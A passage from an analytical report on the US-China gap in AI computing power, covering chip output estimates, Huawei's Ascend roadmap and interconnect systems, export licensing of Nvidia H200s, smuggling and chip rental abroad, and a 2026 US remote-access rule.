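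Google alone adds far more than that to the American side. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. Shipments had doubled from the previous quarter, so even without growth in the fourth quarter, Google will have received 5 million H100e in the last nine months of the year.

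Amazon and AMD also make AI chips, but recent output figures for them are harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. If Nvidia's share of new chips in 2026 were 60%, the total would be about 38 million H100e. Nvidia and Google together produce at least 28 million. China's 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e would therefore be 3–5% of American output, close to the result of comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone.

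American companies also sell many of these chips abroad. In the first half of 2026, 78% of the world's new AI computing power went to the United States, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports Epoch AI's analysis of customs records. If that share holds, the United States will add about 22 to 30 million H100e in 2026, roughly 15 to 27 times what China makes for itself.

### Who has the computing power now?

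The gap in installed computing power is much smaller than the gap in production, because China has also bought and smuggled American chips. The available estimates measure slightly different things:

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | 5 to 1 |
| AI chips acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
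| AI chips owned at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | 14 to 1 |

The oldest figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in similar data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

The second row is more complete. It comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs records and adds China's own production. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, between the second and third rows.

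The last row shows computing power by owner instead of by location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it in data centres outside the United States. The Chinese figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but leaves out chips from Cambricon and other smaller designers. It is lower than the figure for any one of the largest American cloud companies.

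These shares are consistent once smuggled chips are counted. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e, and just over 5% of that is about 0.9 million. Adding the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 gives almost 1.6 million. Epoch AI's other work implies 2 million, and chips from smaller Chinese designers could account for most of the difference. The smuggled total could also be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis's data show over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At two kilowatts a chip, including power for the rest of the data centre, that would be about 750,000 chips, many of them more powerful than an H100.

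Without imports, China's share of the world's AI computing power would fall from about 12% to 6 or 7% in one year. This assumes that China began 2026 with 2 million H100e and added only the 1.1 million that its own companies made. Its total would grow by 55%, while the world's would rise from about 17 million to between 45 and 55 million. In fact, Chinese buyers received more chips from Nvidia than from Huawei in the first half of 2026.

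The gap between the largest data centres is wider than the gap between the national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100e of Huawei chips and uses 170 megawatts. The site has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.2 million H100e, which is more than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined. Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

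### Data-centre spending

American companies also spend far more on data centres. According to Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*, which draws on company figures, the five largest cloud companies spent $256 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and $443 billion in 2025, and planned to spend $645 billion in 2026. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

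There is no equally recent total for China. In December 2025 McGuire reported that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Dividing the American plans for 2026 by those ratios gives Chinese spending of roughly $70–90 billion. The estimate is rough because the ratios are a year old and the American figures include some infrastructure that has little to do with AI.

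A dollar also buys less computing power in China. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed $20,000. The B300 does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. After the price rises of September 2026, a 950DT cost about $37,000. At that price, the B300 does about six times as much arithmetic per dollar and provides nearly twice the bandwidth.

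McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to a lack of chips, since there is no point in building data centres without chips to put in them. If so, extra money would do little to close the spending gap. But Chinese AI companies also have less income to invest. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Companies such as Alibaba can pay for data centres out of their other businesses, so weak AI revenue is probably the smaller obstacle for now, though it would matter more if chips became plentiful.

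### Faster growth and a wider gap

China's output can grow faster than America's while the difference between them gets larger. Epoch AI's case with only Chinese HBM is an example:

| | 2026 | 2028 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million H100e | Just under 1 million | About 2.8× |
| Nvidia | 23 million H100e | Nearly 100 million | About 2.1× |
| Nvidia's output divided by Huawei's | About 200 | About 100 | |
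| Nvidia's output minus Huawei's | 23 million H100e | Nearly 99 million | |

Huawei grows faster than Nvidia in this forecast, and the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's halves in two years. But Nvidia's absolute lead, measured in H100e, more than quadruples, and that lead determines how many more models American companies can train and how many more users they can serve. If the ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in the early 2040s. Neither company could sustain such growth for that long, but the calculation gives a sense of how far behind Huawei starts.

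Huawei's growth rate depends heavily on what the starting figure includes. Its whole output in 2026 was 880,000 H100e, including chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. A rise from there to just under a million in 2028 would be growth of only about 5% a year. Huawei will probably grow faster than that, because some smuggling is likely to continue and it could make more chips like the 950PR.

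Chip counts can also be misleading. Huawei's production almost doubled between 2025 and 2026, from about 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. The computing power of those chips rose by only about half, from roughly 580,000 H100e to 880,000, because most of the new chips were 950s, which are less powerful than the 910C. Over the same period, Nvidia's chip count rose by less than a third, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, but its chips became much more powerful. Worldwide, the computing power of new AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so Huawei fell further behind.

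To match Nvidia's yearly output by 2030, starting from one twenty-sixth of it in 2026, Huawei would have to multiply its output each year by a factor about 2.3 times Nvidia's. If Nvidia only doubled its output each year, Huawei would have to more than quadruple its own.

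## Can design, larger systems and software make up for older factories?

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told customers that mainland China would trail in process nodes "for a relatively long time". Xu proposed to get around the problem by connecting far more chips into one machine. Huawei is also improving its software, and it wants to stack the logic dies of its AI chips by 2030.

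### A faster schedule for the Ascend 960

Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with double the computing power. In September 2026 Huawei brought some of the dates forward. It also split the Ascend 960 into two versions, as it had done with the 950: a DT chip for training models and writing answers, and a PR chip for reading prompts. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT will launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The specifications from the 960DT onward come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which relays an article in The Register. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

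| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Date in 2026 plan | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | On sale | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
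| 980 | None | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them. The reference page *ascend 910* allows one check, because it gives Huawei's figures for a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960s. Per chip, these work out at about 2 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, 4 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and 250 GB of memory. The arithmetic speeds for the 960DT therefore look right, and the memory figure is at worst a little high.

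Epoch AI, assuming the old dates, expected Nvidia's lead per chip in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure is the 35 petaflops of Nvidia's Rubin divided by the 950's 2 petaflops. From early 2027, however, Rubin should be compared with the 960DT, which reduces the lead to under nine times. The new dates only bring forward an improvement that the old plan had scheduled for the end of the year. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 960DT will roughly equal the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

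The change does much less for total output. Huawei will make the 960 on the same SMIC process as the 950, so doubling a chip's speed takes roughly twice the logic silicon, and a wafer yields no more computing power than before. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcer part. Chinese suppliers might supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2027 for about 790,000 950DTs with 96 GB each, or 400,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The same memory would fill only about 260,000 960DTs, worth about 270,000 H100e. If Huawei switched to the new chip without reducing the memory per chip, the computing power it could build with Chinese HBM would fall by a third, and only smuggled memory could make up the difference.

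The earlier date for the 960PR may matter more, because the current PR chip, the 950PR, doesn't use HBM. If the 960PR doesn't either, and Huawei makes it at the 950PR's 2026 rate of 750,000 a year, an extra quarter of production would add about 95,000 H100e, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. SMIC would have to supply twice as much logic silicon per chip as it does for the 950PR to sustain that rate.

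The reported specifications of the Ascend 980 barely change estimates for 2030. Epoch AI had to guess these specifications for its most optimistic scenario. Its guess of 384 GB of memory matches the reported figure, and the reported 8-bit speed is 10% lower than it assumed.

Some of Huawei's planned speed gains do not depend on SMIC. From the 960PR on, its chips perform about four 4-bit operations in the time of one 8-bit operation, compared with two on the 950. Developers can use this only where a model works well enough at such low precision, and an H100e count based on 8-bit speed does not include it. The other gains rely on larger packages. The 970 should have 3.6 times the 8-bit speed of the 950 from a process only about 20% denser, so unless its design improves too, it needs about three times as much logic silicon (3.6 ÷ 1.2). A package that large has more parts that can fail, and each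 failure wastes more parts.

### 384 chips, then 8,192

When many chips run a large model together, engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic within a group of chips joined by an especially fast network. Nvidia's standard group has 72 chips in one rack. In March 2025 Huawei launched a group of 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, which its cloud service rents out as CloudMatrix 384. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips and fills 160 cabinets.

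| System | Chips | Data each chip can send (TB/s) | 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | None (300 at 16-bit) |
| Nvidia rack, Blackwell (B300) | 72 | 0.9 | 970 |
| Nvidia rack, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | 2,500 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | 16,000 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | 1.1 | 16,000 |

Xu said Huawei's Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's coming Rubin rack and 6.7 times its computing power. The first figure counts each two-die Nvidia chip as two processors. If each is counted as one, Huawei would need 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the power.

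Xu also predicted that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful system of its kind for years, but compared it only with Nvidia's systems. Google connects 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips in one pod, according to Epoch AI. Each chip provides 2.3 H100e, so the pod has about 21,000 H100e, compared with about 4,100 for the Atlas 950.

Larger systems do not add chips to the national total either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough to fill 39 Atlas 950s. Huawei advertises a cluster of 64 Atlas 950s, whose chips would take more than a year and a half to make at that rate.

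### Why distant chips get less bandwidth

All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they send it to. This requires a network that can carry everything one half of the chips can send to the other half. For 72 Blackwell chips sending 0.9 terabytes a second each, that is 36 × 0.9, or about 32 terabytes a second. For 8,192 chips sending 1 terabyte a second each, it is about 4,100 terabytes a second.

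The cost of connecting chips rises faster than the number of chips because each switch has a limited number of ports. A system too large for one layer of switches needs a second layer to connect the first, and a still larger system needs a third. Each layer requires more switches, cables and optical modules, and data moving between distant chips has to cross every layer.

Huawei kept full speed between every pair of chips in CloudMatrix 384, but could not do so with 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through a further layer of switches. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but chips in different pods share the links between them. If those links could carry a quarter of what a pod's chips can send, and every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get 0.25 terabytes a second. Huawei has not published the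 actual fraction, which is the most important number for judging the system.

Nvidia's network slows down outside the rack, where each Blackwell chip gets 0.1 terabytes a second, a ninth of its speed inside. For a job spread over a few thousand chips, Huawei's network would be faster than Nvidia's between racks if its shared links deliver more than a tenth of their advertised speed. This comparison supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei may be most competitive in large systems.

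Such a system is best suited to running mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and run. The messages between chips are tiny (Huawei says 96% are two bytes), so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. But if the software places the experts badly, data keeps crossing the shared links and the extra chips sit idle waiting for it.

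### Power and breakdowns

Huawei's approach uses a lot of electricity. Its Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e (170 megawatts ÷ 81,000). Suppose an average Nvidia chip of 2026 equals 3.9 H100e and takes 2 kilowatts, one for the chip and one for the rest of the data centre. Each H100e then needs about half a kilowatt (2 ÷ 3.9), and Huawei would need about four times as much electricity for the same computation. Nvidia's newest chips probably draw more than one kilowatt, so the ratio may be nearer two or three. China has plenty of electricity, so this raises the cost of computing power more than it limits the supply.

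The network uses part of the power. Copper cables can link two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a 160-cabinet system needs optical links, which break down more often. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable and that they could switch away from a fault within 100 nanoseconds. Users have yet to confirm this at the scale of 8,192 chips, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip rack.

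Huawei seems to have drawn the same lesson. Its 2025 plan called for an Atlas 960 system of 15,488 chips in late 2027, but the system it presented in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, has 4,096. The 960E uses half as many chips as an Atlas 950 to reach the same total computing power, so it has fewer connections that can break. It also uses near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light beside the processor. About 5,500 near-packaged units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules. Huawei says the system can train and run models of up to 10 trillion parameters (Li 2026, *Huawei Connect 2026*).

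AsiaOne reports that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to more than 370 customers by September 2026. If most are 384-chip systems, the average customer has about 1,000 chips, which is enough to run models for users or adapt existing ones but far too few to train a leading model.

### CANN and CUDA

A chip also needs software that turns a developer's program into instructions and divides the work among thousands of processors. Nvidia's software is called CUDA, and most AI developers have built their tools on it. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind CUDA.

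Part of the difficulty came from the chips. Older Ascends apply one instruction to a long block of data, which uses silicon efficiently but does not suit code written for Nvidia. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style of programming, even though Huawei was trying to make the dies smaller. The chip also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, so a program that needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places no longer has to fetch four times as much data as it needs.

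Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025 and to open the interfaces of the rest, and has since released many of the components. Outsiders can now find and fix faults themselves, but there are not many outside developers yet. Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, or about 14 for each customer of its linked systems.

Chinese AI companies could speed this up greatly. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading laboratories used its chips intensively and found what was slow. If Chinese laboratories do the same with Ascend, Huawei can fix the software and learn what the next chip should do well. The laboratories have a strong motive to help because they are short of chips, and many already publish their models, so they may share more with Huawei than American companies share with Nvidia. However, Epoch AI notes that they still choose Nvidia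 when they can get it, so Huawei may not see their most demanding work.

DeepSeek has already released tools that let developers use the same Python interface on Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to Huxiu. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than ten Chinese chipmakers had their hardware ready for a new SenseTime model on the day of its release. The model was small, and running a finished model is easier than training one. Chen also cites a government research academy's view that moving models between different makers' chips remains expensive.

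For a year or two, better software could add more computing power than a new factory, because it can improve chips that customers already own. China Telecom, for example, made its training 15–30% faster by fitting a model and its training system to the Ascend 910C. If every user achieved the same speedup, Huawei's 2026 output alone would gain 130,000 to 260,000 H100e of computing power, more than Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM. But China Telecom tuned one model to one chip, so other users may gain less.

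### Stacking logic dies

Huawei hopes its LogicFolding technique will make up for SMIC's lower transistor density. The technique splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. The transistors stay the same size, but two full layers hold twice as many per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Some signals also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, so the circuit can run faster or at a lower voltage.

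The two halves need far more connections than the solder bumps in HBM can provide. Hybrid bonding replaces the bumps with tiny copper pads that join directly. YMTC already uses this method for flash memory, which runs cooler than logic and tolerates more defects.

Huawei's first folded chip is the Kirin phone processor of 2026, in which only the most critical parts have two layers. By Huawei's count, density rose 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei also reports 41% less power and a 13% higher top clock speed, but not at the same time. It measured the power saving at 2.5 gigahertz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 gigahertz and 1.1 volts for the older chip. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage:

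*(2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.61*

The lower settings alone would cut power by 39%, nearly the whole saving. But if the chip performs as well as its predecessor at those settings, as Huawei says, folding made them possible.

Folding is much harder on a large AI chip, first because of yield. The simplest method bonds two whole wafers together, so good dies can be bonded to bad ones and the yields multiply. At the illustrative defect density used earlier for SMIC, 49% of two-die stacks of phone chips would work (0.70²), but only 12% of stacks of the 950's larger dies would (0.35²). Two wafers hold 143 pairs of the larger dies, so they would produce about 17 working stacks, which contain 34 dies, compared with about 100 working dies if left unstacked. As with HBM, testing the dies before stacking avoids much of this loss, but half a circuit is hard to test, and some bonds will fail either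 way.

The second problem is heat. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while one accelerator card built on the 950PR draws up to 600. That is about ten times as much per square millimetre of logic, although memory and other parts account for some of the card's power. In a stack, heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Large dies also warp more and are harder to align.

Stacking logic also worsens a third problem, the limited room for memory connections. Data enters and leaves a logic die at its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area, and so the arithmetic it can do, but only doubles the edge available for memory connections. A second layer of logic adds more arithmetic without adding any edge. Huawei proposes stacking memory directly on the logic and connecting it across the whole surface, which would add further heat and bonding problems.

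Huawei therefore plans to practise on several generations of phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions, before it folds its first AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, in its Feynman generation. With two layers made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, Feynman could exceed 500 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei plans to reach 292 million in its phone chips in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. A Huawei AI chip folded in 2030 would therefore still have a lower transistor density than one Nvidia plans to sell two years earlier.

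Huawei can buy most of the machines it needs to stack chips. Export controls mostly leave out the tools that align, bond and polish wafers, though they cover many that etch and fill the vertical connections, which matter more with three or more layers. Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Naura introduced a Chinese hybrid bonder in March 2026. Besi's sales in China could be for memory chips, so they are only weak evidence that logic stacking is going well.

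### Models trained on Chinese chips

The best evidence that these substitutes work is that Chinese companies have begun to train large models without Nvidia chips. Most of the cases below come from 정 (2026), *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, which draws partly on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

| Developer and model | Chinese chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan, LongCat 2.0 | 50,000 accelerators | Completed training in June 2026 |
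| China Telecom, Xing 4.1 Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Completed every stage from pre-training on |
| ByteDance, Seed-OSS | No number given | Completed pre-training |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | 100,000 | Ran the model in a trial before its release |
| DeepSeek, R2 | No number given | Did not complete a training run |

China Telecom's account is the most specific. The company names the chip and the software, Huawei's MindSpore, and says it trained its 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips, or about 6,600 H100e. Meituan's cluster is more impressive if it does have 50,000 accelerators. At the 910C's speed, they would provide 40,000 H100e, half as much as the whole Horinger site but only about 3% of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chip counts don't show whether training on Chinese chips is economical, because they leave out how long the run took and how often it stopped.

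Zhipu's 100,000 chips, the largest number, were used mainly to run the model, not to train it. Chen reports that the model processed 62 trillion tokens on them during the trial. That is about three hours of demand in China, which used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026.

DeepSeek's failure shows how much the software mattered. When the company tried to train R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The later successes suggest that Huawei's systems have since improved. However, Meituan may have used another maker's chips, and DeepSeek may have attempted something harder. It is now hard to argue that Chinese chips cannot train a large model at all.

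Chinese developers still complain that they have too little computing power. In December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called the shortage the biggest constraint on developing the company's M4 model, which he gave 50 points out of 100. MiniMax had redesigned everything from the model's structure to the hardware to use its chips more efficiently. According to Huxiu, Xu said in the autumn that Ascend production fell far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster and make more. Another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, said China's advanced factories could not supply chips for both phones and AI.

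These companies have a strong incentive to use their chips efficiently, and some of what they learn will carry over to Nvidia's hardware. When they publish their methods, American laboratories can apply them to many times more chips. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist quoted in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), warns that clever chip design will not be enough if factories cannot keep up.

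## How much American computing power can Chinese firms still buy or rent?

Chinese AI developers can supplement Chinese-made chips by buying American ones under licence, renting them in other countries, or getting them from smugglers. The table shows the rough size of each source. The rows cover different periods and some may overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

| Source | H100e | Period |
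|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 1.1–1.5 million | Made in 2026 |
| H200s sold under licence | 40,000–70,000 | Delivered in 2026 |
| Other Nvidia chips sold in China | Perhaps 100,000 | First half of 2026 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 (range 290,000–1.6 million) | All years to the end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | No total; one supplier may have had 300,000 or more | To late 2026 |

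### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 American export limits, and it provides only about 0.15 H100e. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for it anyway, and in July it said it would grant licences. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 performs arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has more and faster memory. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China. Trump had declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of the newer Blackwell chip made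 for China.

Since January 2026 the bureau has reviewed applications for such chips case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. To qualify, a chip must stay below 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 21,000 points of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H200:

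*1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800*

The text in the Federal Register (2026) adds conditions on each sale. For each product, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to American customers. The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that the chips must also pass an inspection in the United States and are subject to a 25% duty.

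### How many H200s arrived?

In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May, about ten Chinese companies had approval to buy them, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that none had shipped, partly because of Beijing's security concerns. In July, another official said that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

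In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. These were mostly H200s and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Tencent had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

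EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so the total does not measure deliveries. The best evidence on deliveries comes from Reuters's sources, who said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means four to seven, that makes 40,000 to 70,000 chips, or 5–8% of the number approved.

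Some of those chips may not be on the mainland. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the American licences require buyers to use the chips inside China, but Chinese regulators have told them to use the chips only abroad. Blockport is a minor outlet and seems to misdate the approvals, so this needs better confirmation. If true, the conflict would help explain why so few chips moved. It would also fit The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, because chips in Hong Kong might satisfy both rules. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing may treat it as outside the mainland.

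These small numbers seem to conflict with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Few of those can have been H200s, so most were probably weaker or older models. If they were all H20s, they would amount to about 100,000 H100e, less than a third of what Huawei's 572,000 chips provided in the same months. Nvidia's 34% share of China's market by number of chips therefore probably overstates its share of new computing power by a lot. (If smuggled Blackwells are in IDC's count, the share would be higher.)

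Nvidia told Reuters in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Chen reports that the company forecast $130 billion of revenue for its fourth quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre computing in China. It had also left China out of its February forecast, before any H200s had been delivered, so the November forecast is weaker evidence than the halt in shipments.

### McGuire's three million H200s

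When Trump made his announcement, McGuire estimated the effect of Nvidia exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. China would acquire more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even on McGuire's aggressive assumptions about Huawei.

Newer figures support those dates. All Chinese designers together will probably make at least 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Huawei's output of computing power grew by about half that year. At the same pace, China's total would pass 3 million in 2029:

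*1.1 million × 1.5³ ≈ 3.7 million*

If output doubled every year instead, it would reach 4.4 million in 2028. Both calculations are generous, because Huawei's growth in 2026 relied partly on stockpiled memory.

The H200s would also have brought in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States does not let China buy separately. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of it, so 3 million would have held about 420 million gigabytes, twice the capacity of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese firms had acquired by the end of 2024.

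Deliveries came to only 1–2% of McGuire's figure. The figure was a realistic measure of demand, since companies applied to ship even more than that in six months. But shipments that large were hardly possible under the rule Washington adopted in January. To send 3 million H200s to China, Nvidia would have needed to ship 6 million to American customers, and Epoch AI expects it to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, most of them newer models. Sales from earlier years might also count, but they probably wouldn't raise the limit to 3 million.

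The approvals were still large compared with Chinese production. If every approved chip had arrived, they would have added roughly 880,000 H100e, as much as Huawei will make in 2026.

Another of McGuire's comparisons quickly became outdated. If four Chinese companies had split the 3 million chips equally and each had put its share in one place, each site would have been nearly three times as powerful as the largest AI data centre of December 2025. SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has about 1.2 million H100e, compared with 750,000 at each of those hypothetical sites.

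### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau repeated that view in 2014.

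US export controls limit Chinese companies' ability to own advanced chips abroad. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed on 31 May that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement already existed, but exporters had become unsure about it after the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broader licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse such licences for chips like the H200. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China.

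Other companies therefore bought the chips and rented them out. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

*U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the US government has not put a figure on this trade, so only rough limits are possible. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy 300,000 chips. Those chips would provide 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if all were of the H100's generation, or nearly 700,000 if all were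 early Blackwells.

Both figures assume that Nvidia delivered everything and that Megaspeed rented all of it to Chinese customers. The higher figure also looks too large because it would give one Singapore company almost a quarter of the AI computing power outside the United States and China. Epoch AI's estimates put that share at about 18% of the world total, which would have been about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and it had to serve Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states as well. But even 300,000 H100e is a third of Huawei's output for 2026, so rented chips could easily be among the largest sources of computing power for Chinese developers.

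### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. The details below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), except for the size threshold, which comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

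Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving any of these companies on this scale after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

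"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, either at one data centre or across several that work together as one. That is not a large number of chips:

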